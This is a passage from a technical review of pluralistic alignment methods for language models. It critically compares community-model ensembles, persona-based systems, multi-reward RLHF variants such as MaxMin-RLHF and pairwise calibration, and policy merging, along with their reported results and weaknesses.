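Modular Pluralism came first on all four. The human judges and GPT-4 also preferred its answers to those of each alternative. The instructed model came closest there, although its answers often followed a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. Across all general models, the system raised coverage of values by an average of 68.5% in relative terms.

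These results date from 2024, and developers have since replaced every general model involved: Llama 2, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5. A current general model may already cover more of the views that the community models supplied, and it may be better at merging them.

The coverage percentages depend heavily on the program that checks the answers. The table uses the team's second checker, which found 54.9% of the listed values in Modular Pluralism's answers, while their main checker found 29.0%. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

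Part of the improvement on survey questions may come from averaging alone. Suppose a population splits evenly between two answers and a plain model puts 95% on the first. If four of six comments leave the model at 95% and the other two lower it to 5%, the average is 65%, which is much closer to the true 50%. This improvement would appear even if the comments had nothing to do with that population. None of the three alternatives averages over several comments, so the tests can't separate the effect of community knowledge from that of averaging.

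Some other measurements are consistent with this explanation. On American survey questions, the entropy of ChatGPT's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over the possible answers, rose from 0.40 to 0.71. On the moral dilemmas, Llama 3's predictions moved closer to an even split in contested cases, where their distance from the target fell from 0.39 to 0.33. But its predictions also became slightly less certain in clear cases. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation. The version of ChatGPT without alignment training already spread its predictions widely, and its entropy barely changed, but its distance from countries' survey answers still fell from 0.360 to 0.274.

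### From the comments to the final answer

The design depends on the general model using the comments it receives. To check this, the team counted a comment as reflected if at least one sentence of the final answer followed from it, even if the general model dropped most of the comment's argument. On average, 51.2% of comments met this test. The rate was higher for comments from the Reddit models (57.7%) than for those from the news models (44.7%), and the researchers found no significant bias against left, centre or right.

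In the other direction, 33.8% of the sentences in the final answers followed from no community's comment. The general model had added them itself.

In one of the team's examples, about taking down 4chan, a community model raised the risk that closing the forum could push its users somewhere more hidden, and the final answer included this point. In another, about putting an injured animal out of its misery, none of the six comments opposed the idea, but the final answer also mentioned people who believe that humans have no right to decide when an animal's life should end. The general model added that sentence, which made the answer more balanced, but a reader could not distinguish it from one supplied by a community model.

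The six comments on the injured animal may agree partly because of how the team trained the models. All six models started from the same assistant, which had already learned to answer questions in a helpful and moderate tone. The team then trained each model on its own text collection in a single pass, with very small adjustments. Such light training may leave the models more alike than the communities are.

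Merging also requires a capable general model. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Modular Pluralism lowered the coverage of values from 16.8% to 15.0%. It raised coverage from 17.1% to 29.4% with the 13-billion version and from 19.3% to 36.3% with the 70-billion version. The team attributes this to larger models being better at summarising several documents at once, which the general model has to do.

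### Whose texts the models learned from

The team built the six default communities from existing collections of news and Reddit discussions, sorted by political leaning, and did not ask readers or forum members whether the resulting models represented them. A model trained on right-leaning news learns what journalists write for a conservative audience, which may differ from what conservatives think. The sources were also mostly American.

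On the international surveys, Modular Pluralism reduced the distance from Americans' answers by 25.8% but from Nigerians' by only 9.3%, the largest and smallest gains among seven countries. In one configuration, which used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without alignment training, adding the community models increased the distance to Nigerians' answers from 0.274 to 0.296. Telling the same model to reflect diverse perspectives, without the community models, reduced the distance to 0.260.

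The team then tested the design's main promise, that developers can add a missing community without disturbing the rest. They trained a new model for each continent on descriptions of cultural norms, then added either the Asian or the African one to the six existing models. The Asian model reduced the distance from Japanese and Indian answers by an average of 5.2%, and the African model reduced the distance from Nigerian and Kenyan answers by 6.7%. Results for other countries stayed about the same. This supports the claim, but the effect is small, since 6.7% of a distance of 0.3 is 0.02. One reason may be that the system gives every community model equal weight by default, so with one new model among seven, six-sevenths of the prediction for Nigeria still came from the general model's reading of mostly American comments.

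Replacing the American models altogether did not help either. With ChatGPT, a pool of continental models had an average distance of 0.322 from countries' survey answers, compared with 0.316 for the original pool. Combining the two pools reduced the distance to 0.300 and raised coverage of values from 29.0% to 37.8%. On American survey questions, the continental models made predictions worse.

Training a model for every country would require a text collection for each. Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Palette*, avoid this by training five continental models and blending them for each country. A component called a gate reads the user's prompt P and gives each continent a weight:

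G(P) = softmax(h_P · W),

where h_P is the general model's internal representation of the prompt, W is a table of numbers that links such representations to continents, and the softmax function turns the five results into positive weights that add up to 1. The system then mixes the weights of the five models themselves:

Θ = Θ_shared ⊕ Σ_C G(P)_C · Θ_C.

Here Θ_shared is the part all five models share, Θ_C is the part that differs by continent, and ⊕ combines the two parts into one model. When a question is about a given country, all five continental models write drafts, and the blended model rewrites them from that country's point of view. Yuan and colleagues report that this method outperformed five others across 18 countries.

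However, the continental models learned from GPT-4o rather than from people on those continents. The researchers took 7,805 questions from PRISM, a dataset of real conversations between language models and people born in 75 countries, and had GPT-4o write an African, American, Asian, European and Oceanian answer to each. When they plotted the data, the continents overlapped heavily in the original PRISM material but formed five distinct clusters in the synthetic answers. Yuan and colleagues consider this an improvement because they think the real data failed to capture cultural distinctions. But the overlap may be accurate, in which case GPT-4o exaggerated the differences between continents and the models learned the exaggeration.

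### How much weight each community gets

Under distributional pluralism, the weights decide the result. Suppose three community models lead to a "yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. With equal weights, the system's answer is

(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.53.

Now suppose a developer splits the first community into two, perhaps its younger and older members, and the two new models behave identically. The answer becomes

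(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.63.

The first community's share of the result has grown from a third to a half, although nobody has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani warn about this weakness of equal weighting, which lets whoever draws the boundaries between communities influence the result without changing any model.

Weighting by population solves the problem. If the three communities make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, the answer is

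0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.43.

Splitting the first community into two groups of 10% each leaves this unchanged, because the two halves share the original 20%.

Population weights require that each person belong to exactly one community and that the communities' sizes have been measured. The default communities in Modular Pluralism do not meet the first condition. A person may read centrist news and also post in a left-leaning forum, and many people do neither. "Right-leaning Reddit" has no correct population share in a system that also has a model for right-leaning news. Modular Pluralism gives the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents as an example of suitable weights, but these would fit a different set of models.

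Developers may also have good reasons to choose weights that don't match the population. One who wants to protect small groups may give them more than their share, and one who wants to help the worst-served group would choose different weights again. But changing the weights only shifts probability among answers that at least one model in the pool leads to, and cannot add new answers.

The same problem is more serious when outsiders can contribute models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, asked 236 researchers for models they had trained and received 61. They combined up to 32 of these using 14 published methods. A contributor who submitted many copies of one model could take over any method that selects a single model for each question. Methods that combine the whole pool were more resistant. The team also placed two malicious models in a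 pool of eight and had a language model choose among the eight from their descriptions. Accuracy fell by as much as 73% in relative terms, because most questions went to a malicious model.

Selection also became less reliable in larger pools, even without any bad actors, because the right model is harder to find among 32 candidates than among four. The steerable form of Modular Pluralism relies on picking one comment, so that choice gets harder as more communities join.

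Feng and colleagues recommend deeper integration for large pools of models. Their three best methods all retrain the contributed models to work together. One method, model swarms, correctly judged 77.3% of cases in a test of whether a value supports or opposes an action, while the large single models used for comparison scored 54% to 56%. But model swarms adjusts the models' weights to improve their performance on sample questions, which gives it an advantage over a model used as released. Retraining also removes much of the design's original appeal, because adding a community now means adjusting the other communities' models. The contributors were academic laboratories with different research interests, so the study shows how to combine many models but gives little evidence of how well the process preserves communities' values.

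### A test on health questions

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested Modular Pluralism on questions about health, where religion, culture and personal values often lead people to different decisions. The researchers filtered existing datasets, including three of the four that the Modular Pluralism team had used, to get about 13,600 situations and 5,200 multiple-choice questions. Human reviewers checked a 10% sample and agreed that about 80% of the items concerned health. The researchers reused the original community models with eight general models and kept the same main measures.

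The results were much worse than in the original tests. With general models that had gone through alignment training, Modular Pluralism's answers covered an average of 20% of the listed values, compared with 26% for the plain models and 30% for the models instructed to be diverse. The instructed version did better than Modular Pluralism on all eight aligned models, and the plain version did better on seven. (The paper claims that both also did better on every model without alignment training, but its results show exceptions for Llama 3 and ChatGPT.) Modular Pluralism also did worse on steering. The gap was smaller in matching survey distributions, where Modular Pluralism was sometimes the best.

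One test item is about donating a kidney when the donor has only one. The instructed model's response mentioned unequal access to healthcare and cultural and religious beliefs, while Modular Pluralism's response was mostly advice to consult a doctor and weigh the risks.

Some of the shortfall arises because the checker looks for each value sentence by sentence, which gives longer answers more chances to match. ChatGPT's answers averaged 11.6 sentences when it was instructed to be diverse but only 5.2 under Modular Pluralism, whose summaries often put several arguments in one sentence. Dividing coverage by the number of sentences puts Modular Pluralism ahead on six of the eight models. This calculation favors short answers too much, since the first few sentences usually contain the most obvious values, but it suggests that the method loses partly because its answers are short. In comparisons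 with the instructed model, human judges also rated Modular Pluralism more favorably than GPT-4 did.

Shetty and colleagues also found that many values are lost when the general model turns the community models' comments into a final answer. The six comments together covered 47.8% of the listed values, but no aligned general model covered more than about 25% in its final answer, so the general models left out about half of the values in the comments, or more. Some loss is unavoidable because six comments contain far more sentences than one answer. The researchers attribute part of the problem to the order of the comments, because the general model favoured some positions in the list over others.

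Swapping in different models did little to improve coverage. Replacing the political community models with cultural ones raised coverage by 2.5 percentage points with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 1.3 with Llama 3 and 0.1 with Gemma. Using a mental-health model as the general model lowered coverage from 15.2% to 12.0%. These results suggest that a developer can't fix a gap in coverage simply by adding a specialist model. The experiments did not test a pool built for the purpose, with models trained on texts from patients, nurses or religious communities.

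### Roles instead of communities

In the same study, the researchers replaced the community models with one ordinary model playing different roles. Comments from six roles covered 44.2% of the listed values, nearly as many as comments from the six trained community models, and ten roles covered 49.4%. If an ordinary model playing a patient or a public health official can comment on health about as well as a community model, the extra training may not be worth the effort.

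Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, developed this into a system called EthosAgents. For each situation s, a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, invents six personas p₁, …, p₆. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. One example is the "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian who represents public health systems and values collective wellbeing. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes a comment yᵢ of about 180 words from each persona's point of view:

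pᵢ ~ P(p | s), then yᵢ ~ P(y | s, pᵢ).

The symbol ~ means that the model draws one result from the probabilities on the right. The general model combines the six comments in the same three ways as in Modular Pluralism. No step requires a community's texts or any additional training.

The table shows the percentage of listed values that each method covered on the health benchmark, using aligned models. The column for instructed models comes from Shetty and colleagues, because Zhong and colleagues left that method out of their comparison.

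| General model | Plain | Instructed to be diverse | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

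EthosAgents beat Modular Pluralism on all seven models, but a one-sentence instruction beat EthosAgents on four of them. The large gain for Qwen2.5 14B is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists 25.5% for what appears to be the same set-up, and that is below the plain model's score. On steering, EthosAgents had the highest accuracy on six of the seven models, between 58% and 67%, and it came closest to the target distributions on all seven. Both comparisons again leave out the instructed model.

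Zhong and colleagues also used the general-purpose tests from 2024, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. EthosAgents covered 30.0% of the listed values, and Modular Pluralism covered 22.2% in their rerun. The original team had reported 29.4% for Modular Pluralism with the same general model, so most of EthosAgents' advantage depends on the lower figure from the rerun.

With Qwen2.5 7B, a single persona raised coverage from the plain model's 32.4% to 38.0%, and all six raised it to 44.3%. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from one persona, even though a single persona adds no disagreement. This is probably because the prompt tells the model to name two or three moral values and the relevant rights or duties in its comments, and the benchmark scores answers on whether they include values, rights and duties. Human judges preferred EthosAgents' answers to the plain model's, but the judges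 were two of the paper's co-authors, and they agreed with each other only modestly.

The personas can be generic and repetitive. For a case about refusing to share junk food with a very obese person, DeepSeek-R1 produced roles such as "Food Owner" and "Bystander", and at least three of the six personas made similar points about health. Modular Pluralism's community models at least learned from texts that people had written for their own purposes. EthosAgents can represent only the stakeholders that its persona-writing model generates, so a community that this model has little information about is likely to be missing again.

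## Several reward functions or sets of weights

Community models and invented personas both require a developer to decide in advance which perspectives an assistant should draw on. In other designs, developers look for those perspectives in comparisons people have already made. They fit several reward models to people's choices instead of one for everyone, or they train several sets of model weights and combine them when a request arrives.

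### Groups hidden in the comparisons

Suppose 100 people each choose between a blunt and a gentle reply to someone with bad news, and between a short and a long explanation of a tax rule. Fifty prefer the blunt reply, and fifty prefer the short explanation. If these are the same fifty people, the data contain two groups with opposite tastes, and a program can find the groups without knowing anybody's age, religion or politics. A single reward model gives both replies the same score and both explanations the same score, so its scores don't show that the two choices are linked.

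The main argument for keeping disagreement in the training signal is that pooling can erase patterns in people's choices, and no later instruction to the model can restore them. Looking for these patterns also avoids relying on demographic labels. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

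### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed the method that most later work in this area starts from. (RLHF is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They first prove a limit on pooled training. Let η(u) be group u's share of the comparisons. Compare the policy trained on pooled data with the policy that would suit group u best, and measure both by group u's own reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The group's loss is then at least

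c × ε × (1 − η(u)) / β².

Here β is the strength of the penalty and c combines constants that depend on the model. The quantity ε measures how distinctive group u is. It is the total variation distance between group u's preferences and those of some other group j, minus the largest distance between j and any remaining group. Small and distinctive groups therefore lose most, and a weaker penalty increases the loss, as in the earlier calculation of how pooling affects a minority. The bound applies only when ε is positive, so it does not establish a loss for a group with middling views.

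Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but the difficulty isn't specific to pooled rewards. No single policy can be ideal for two groups that want different answers, however many reward functions the developer has. The researchers accept this, and one part of their method finds the groups while another chooses a compromise between them.

**Finding the groups.** The developer chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The procedure then alternates between two steps. In the assignment step, it takes each person h and calculates how probable all of that person's choices are under each reward model:

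L(h, u) = Π σ( r_u(x, chosen answer) − r_u(x, rejected answer) ),

where the product runs over h's comparisons. It assigns the person to the model with the highest result. In the fitting step, it retrains each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it. Better models lead to better assignments, and the steps repeat until little changes. Statisticians call this approach expectation–maximisation.

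The method doesn't require group labels, but it does require several comparisons from each person and a record of who made each one. Suppose one reward model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4. The first model makes a single choice only 1.75 times as likely as the second does, but it makes ten choices together about 270 times as likely.

**Choosing a policy.** The developer then looks for the policy that maximises

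(lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In each round of training with the maximin objective, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward. The objective comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

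In a small test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced positive, short ones. These preferences are easy to satisfy together, so the test shows that pooled training missed a compromise, but it doesn't show that maximin training can settle a real conflict.

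A larger test used three pairs of opposing preferences from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023): answers an elementary school pupil could understand versus answers only a PhD student could follow, concise versus thorough answers, and friendly versus unfriendly answers. GPT-4 played the users, 40 on each side. The alternating procedure sorted every user correctly after four rounds.

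The researchers also trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the first pair and checked how often it predicted users' choices:

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Majority's choices predicted | Minority's choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With twice as many people on one side, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

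They then trained policies from Tulu 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 judge how often each policy's answers beat the original model's by a given group's standard:

| Group's preference | Maximin | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school level (majority) | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| PhD level (minority) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise (majority) | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
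| Thorough (minority) | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly (majority) | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly (minority) | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Compared with the 10:1 policies, maximin gained 10 to 15 points for the minority, and the majority lost nothing. However, the maximin policy appears to have learned from equal numbers of users on each side, so the pooled policy with equal groups is the fairer comparison. Against that policy, the minority gained two to eight points. The test had only 50 prompts, so a difference of two points is about one prompt.

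The maximin rule also requires the developer to put the groups' scores on a common scale, but people's comparisons don't determine which scale is right. A Bradley–Terry reward model uses only differences between scores. If a developer adds 10 to every score in one group's reward model, the model predicts the same choices, but the other group may now appear to be the worst off, and training will then favour that group. Jang and colleagues got better results from one reward model that was given the relevant preference in its prompt than from several separate models, and they suspect that the separate models' scores were hard to make comparable.

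### Sharing data between groups

Fitting a separate reward model to each group leaves small groups with very little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review test with minorities of different sizes. Maximin training brought the two groups' results close to parity only when the minority reached about 20%. Below that, the training meant to help the minority relied on a poor estimate of what the minority wanted.

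Their solution is to learn part of the reward function from everyone. A reward model first turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, φ(x, y), and then combines these into a score using a set of parameters θ. MaxMin-RLHF estimates θ separately for each group. SharedRep-RLHF instead sets

θ_u = B × w_u.

The columns of B represent traits that matter to people in general, such as brevity or correctness, and the system learns them from all the comparisons. The list w_u records how much group u cares about each trait, so a small group's comparisons are needed only to estimate a few weights rather than a whole reward model.

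Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, not just the group's own. For a group that supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons, this would make the sampling part of the error bound about ten times smaller than if it depended on the group's comparisons alone. The bound looks optimistic for very small groups, since w_u still depends only on the group's own comparisons and would be undetermined for a group that supplied none.

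The researchers tested the method on film reviews, school mathematics and conversations with a single exchange. In the new film review tests, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted positive ones but also put a 30% weight on brevity. In school mathematics, both groups put a 20% weight on correct answers, but the majority otherwise wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. These are the minority's average scores for reviews and mathematics:

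| Minority's share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.808 on film reviews and about 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing learned traits between groups helped a great deal when the minority was tiny. In mathematics, where the groups' main preferences conflicted, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%. This is probably because traits learned mostly from the majority describe an unusual minority imperfectly, which matters less than a lack of data when the minority is tiny but more when it is larger.

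Chen and Rege (2024), in *PAL*, share data between individuals rather than between fixed groups. They use the ideal point model, in which answers and people occupy positions in the same space and each person prefers the nearer answer. The system learns a few prototype positions p₁, …, p_K and places each person i at a weighted average of them:

aᵢ = Σ_k w_ik p_k, where each person's weights add up to 1.

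A scale for answers might run from 0, for maximum brevity, to 10, for maximum detail, with a prototype at each end. A person with a weight of 0.7 on brevity and 0.3 on detail sits at 3, so prefers an answer at 2 to one at 6. Because the prototypes already exist, the system can place a new user after only a few comparisons. Chen and Rege report accuracy competitive with strong alternatives on text summaries, generated images and a partly synthetic set of personas. People no longer have to belong wholly to one group, but the system cannot accurately place someone whose view lies outside the range of the prototypes.

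### Weights that depend on the prompt

A person may want brevity from a recipe and detail from a medical explanation, so fixed group weights can be wrong even when the groups are real. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the weight of each reward function vary with the prompt x:

P(A preferred to B | x) = Σ_k f_k(x) × σ( r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B) ).

A small neural network, the router, computes the weights f_k(x). The system learns the reward functions and the router together from ordinary comparisons, without knowing who made them. A penalty discourages the router from giving one reward function all the weight.

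The router then trains on a small number of comparisons that come with a description of what the user wants. After each comparison, it raises the weight of the reward functions that predicted the choice well:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−loss/τ).

A reward function's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice, and τ controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose two reward functions start with equal weights and give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the person's choice. With τ = 1, their new weights are two-thirds and one-third.

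Shen and colleagues tested the system on two datasets that rate answers on qualities such as humour, verbosity and factual accuracy. The router learned from 50 examples for each quality. On the first dataset, the system predicted 82.2% of choices, compared with 78.4% for fixed weights and 65.9% for a single reward model. On the second, the figures were 78.3%, 76.0% and 76.3%, in the same order. The router was sometimes less accurate than fixed weights on individual qualities. For verbosity, its accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 90.1% for fixed weights.

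The paper describes its reward functions as belonging to subpopulations, but its tests concern qualities of writing, and the same person can want humour at one time and accuracy at another. On a disputed question, the prompt may give no sign of the user's values. For example, someone who asks whether to move a parent into a care home has not said whether duty or independence matters more to them. Without further context, the router can only choose the mixture typical for such questions.

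### Merging sets of weights

Jang and colleagues keep separate policies as well as separate preferences. They started from Tulu 7B, an earlier version of the model in the maximin experiments, and trained one policy for each of the six preferences. GPT-4 supplied the comparisons. When a user asks for a combination, such as simple, thorough and friendly answers, the system merges the weights of the relevant policies:

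θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_nθ_n, where w₁ + … + w_n = 1.

This method, called Personalized Soups, produces a single model with the user's chosen mixture of preferences. Generating an answer takes the compute of one model rather than three.

Merging reduces training when there are many preferences. With ten pairs of opposing preferences, users could ask for 1,024 combinations, but a developer would have to train only 20 policies. To test this, the researchers added sassy and sarcastic styles, which doubled the number of combinations from 8 to 16. They trained two new policies without retraining the others. In GPT-4's evaluations, the merged models had a 59% win rate against a rival policy retrained on all 16 combinations.

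That rival is a single policy that reads the user's preferences in its prompt and is trained on every combination of them. In the original test with eight combinations, GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 53% of the comparisons that had a winner, but human judges preferred the single policy in 56%. Both methods did better on average than telling the untrained model what the user wanted. That comparison used a small model in 2023, and current models follow style instructions much more reliably. Ordinary pooled training won when GPT-4 judged general helpfulness and ignored personal preferences.

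Merging keeps response modes separate only if the merging weights differ between users. If a developer fixes the weights for everyone, the merged model is again one shared compromise. Jang and colleagues likewise note that several reward functions with constant weights reduce to a single general objective.

Merging opposed policies also leads back to averaging. Take a simplified model whose weights directly set the log-odds of answer A against answer B. One policy gives A 99% of the time, so its log-odds are about 4.6. The other gives B 99% of the time, with log-odds of −4.6. Merging them in a ratio of 70 to 30 gives

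0.7 × 4.6 − 0.3 × 4.6 = 1.84,

which means A about 86% of the time for everyone who asks. An even merge gives each answer half the time. In a real network the weights don't act so simply, and a merged model might produce some answer that neither side wants. Jang and colleagues never merged opposites, since each simulated user had one preference from each pair. Their experiments support merging for preferences that one answer can satisfy together.

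*MPO* (2025), a later paper on mixing policies trained for different preferences, explains that maximin training is a form of weighted averaging. The lowest reward of any group equals the lowest weighted average of the groups' rewards over all possible weights. Maximin training therefore optimises an average whose weights move towards whichever group is worst off instead of reflecting the groups' sizes.

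### What a router adds

A small example shows what separate policies can achieve that a shared policy cannot. Suppose 70% of people want answer A and 30% want answer B. A group's score is the probability that its members get the answer they want, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single policy that gives A with probability p has an average score of

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

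The average is highest at p = 1, so the policy with the best average always gives A. The maximin policy instead maximises the smaller of p and 1 − p, which gives p = 0.5. If each answer has its own policy and a router picks the right one 80% of the time for both groups, everyone has an 80% chance of getting the answer they want.

| Design | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average per person |
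|---|---|---|---|
| Best average policy | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Maximin policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two policies and a router | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Maximin helps the minority here at a large loss to the majority, because no compromise is available. If we add an answer C that gives everyone a score of 0.6, the maximin policy chooses it, while the policy with the best average still gives A. Maximin is therefore most useful when an acceptable compromise exists but has a lower average score than the majority's favourite.

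The router's advantage depends on its accuracy. If it is equally accurate for both groups, it beats the maximin policy as soon as it does better than chance, but it has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat the average policy's overall score. Equal accuracy is also a strong assumption. A router that is right for 95% of the majority and 45% of the minority has an overall accuracy of

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80.

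It looks as good as the router in the table, but the minority does worse than under maximin. A router trained only for overall accuracy tends towards this result, because assigning everyone to the majority is already right 70% of the time. Developers should therefore report a router's accuracy for each group. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, and clusters found in comparisons may not identify the groups reliably.

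### Matching the split without finding groups

Halpern and colleagues avoid the question of who belongs where. They look for a set of reward functions whose votes match people's votes. Each function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score A above B should equal the share of people who prefer A:

Σ_j α_j × [1 if r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B), otherwise 0] = P(A preferred to B).

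They call this property pairwise calibration and measure departures from it by the average squared difference between the share of people who prefer an answer and the total weight of the functions that favour it. If 70% of people prefer A to B, ten equally weighted functions are calibrated on that pair when seven of them favour A. The developer can then train a separate policy on each function. Users can see all the policies' answers or choose a policy, or the developer can pick one at random in proportion to its function's weight.

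The researchers give up on finding groups because vote shares do not contain enough information. In the earlier example, 100 people chose between blunt and gentle replies and between short and long explanations. If the dataset records only that each question split 50–50, the people who like blunt replies may all like short explanations, they may all like long ones, or there may be four groups of 25, one for each combination. All three populations produce identical vote shares, so more data of this kind could not distinguish them.

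A perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally hard to find, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. The number of functions needed grows no faster than 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. In practice, they train one function at a time, each on the part of the disagreement among people that the existing functions get wrong, and then recalculate all the weights.

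They tested this on four datasets with several judgments per comparison, three with human judgments and one with automated scores. Two to four functions matched the recorded splits more closely than any single function could by voting for one answer in each pair. That is a low bar, because a vote for A on a 70–30 split has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, while an ordinary reward model can express the split as a probability of 0.7. The advantage of the set is that its members rank answers differently and can each guide a separate policy. The researchers checked the differences in ranking on 100 sampled answers per prompt but did not train the policies.

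Reward functions calibrated on pairs may match every two-way vote and still mispredict how many people would rank an answer first among ten. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested issues, which are often those where communities' values differ most, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than calibration.

### Whether a cluster is a community

Chakraborty and colleagues' procedure uses information that vote shares leave out, namely which choices came from the same person, so it could distinguish the three populations in the example. But it always returns as many groups as the developer asks for. If people are spread evenly along a scale from brevity to detail and the developer asks for two groups, the procedure will split the scale somewhere near the middle. Two people just on either side of the split will then be in different groups, although they agree with each other more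 than with most members of their own groups.

The perfect sorting in the maximin experiment is weak evidence about real communities because half of the simulated users followed one written preference, half followed its opposite, and the researchers asked for exactly two clusters. Mukherjee and colleagues assumed that everyone's group was already known. The experiments show that the methods can use sharply separated groups, without showing that human preferences divide this way.

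A more convincing test would begin with people who made many comparisons on several topics. Researchers could cluster them on half the topics and check whether the same people cluster together on the other half. They could then show each cluster's members the answers its reward function scores highest and ask whether those answers express their views. Good prediction alone would not be enough, as Wu and Bodhwani warn. However, a cluster that exists only in one dataset may still improve a model's answers.

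### Groups too small to form a cluster

Suppose three groups make up 60%, 35% and 5% of a population, and a developer asks for two clusters. The procedure assigns the smallest group to whichever reward model predicts its choices better. If that is the 35% group's model, the smallest group makes up one-eighth of the cluster. Maximin training then protects the cluster's average, which mostly reflects the 35% group. The smallest group can lose as much as it would under a single reward model, although the developer's figures show every group doing well.

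Asking for more clusters may separate the group, but that leaves few comparisons from which to learn its preferences, and shared traits help only to the extent that the group cares about the same things as others. Even if this works, the maximin rule ignores group size, so in the two-answer example the policy gives each answer half the time whether the split is 70–30 or 99–1. In the second case, 99% of people lose half their score for the benefit of 1%. Unlike with the equal weights in Modular Pluralism, a community gains nothing by being split into identical halves, since the lowest score stays the same. But recognising one small group with unusual demands can change the policy for everyone.

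Pairwise calibration has the opposite weakness, because leaving out a small group barely changes its error measure. If 5% of people disagree with everyone else on every pair, leaving them out adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the average squared error.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration, but this can remove a minority's function too. They score each function by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a random pair of answers. In a perfectly calibrated set, one version of their rule removes any function whose disagreement rate is more than five times the lowest achievable rate. Suppose 90% of people take one side on every pair and 10% take the other. The majority's function has a disagreement rate of 10%, and the minority's has a rate of 90%. The limit is five times 10%, or 50%, so the rule removes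 the minority's function. The squared error rises only to 0.01, which is below the theorem's bound of 0.0625.

The disagreement score measures how rare a view is, not whether it is harmful. Shen and colleagues suggest a more content-based check, in which developers test each reward function on safety datasets and have people read the answers it scores highest before deciding whether to switch it off.

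## One model steered to a group, a value or a range of views

A large language model has learned from text by people of many countries, religions and political views, so it may already be able to give roughly the answers that many of them would. If so, a developer can steer it to the perspective a request needs instead of building a model for each community. The health tests gave this idea some support. With every general model tested, EthosAgents, whose comments come from one ordinary model playing six roles, covered more of the listed values than Modular Pluralism did.

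Steering one model is usually cheaper because the developer stores and updates a single set of weights. It also doesn't require a fixed list of communities, so a user can ask for the view of a Catholic nurse in Manila even if no one prepared for that request. But the model will answer even if it has learned little about such people, and the user can't easily tell a well-informed answer from a guess.

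Ordinary assistant training may also make these perspectives harder to reach. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* reports that models trained only to predict text are easier to steer and better at matching a population's answers than instruction-tuned models, although they follow instructions poorly. Supporters of a single steered model can therefore accept that current assistants represent minorities badly but blame the training rather than the use of one model.

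### Labels and value profiles in the prompt

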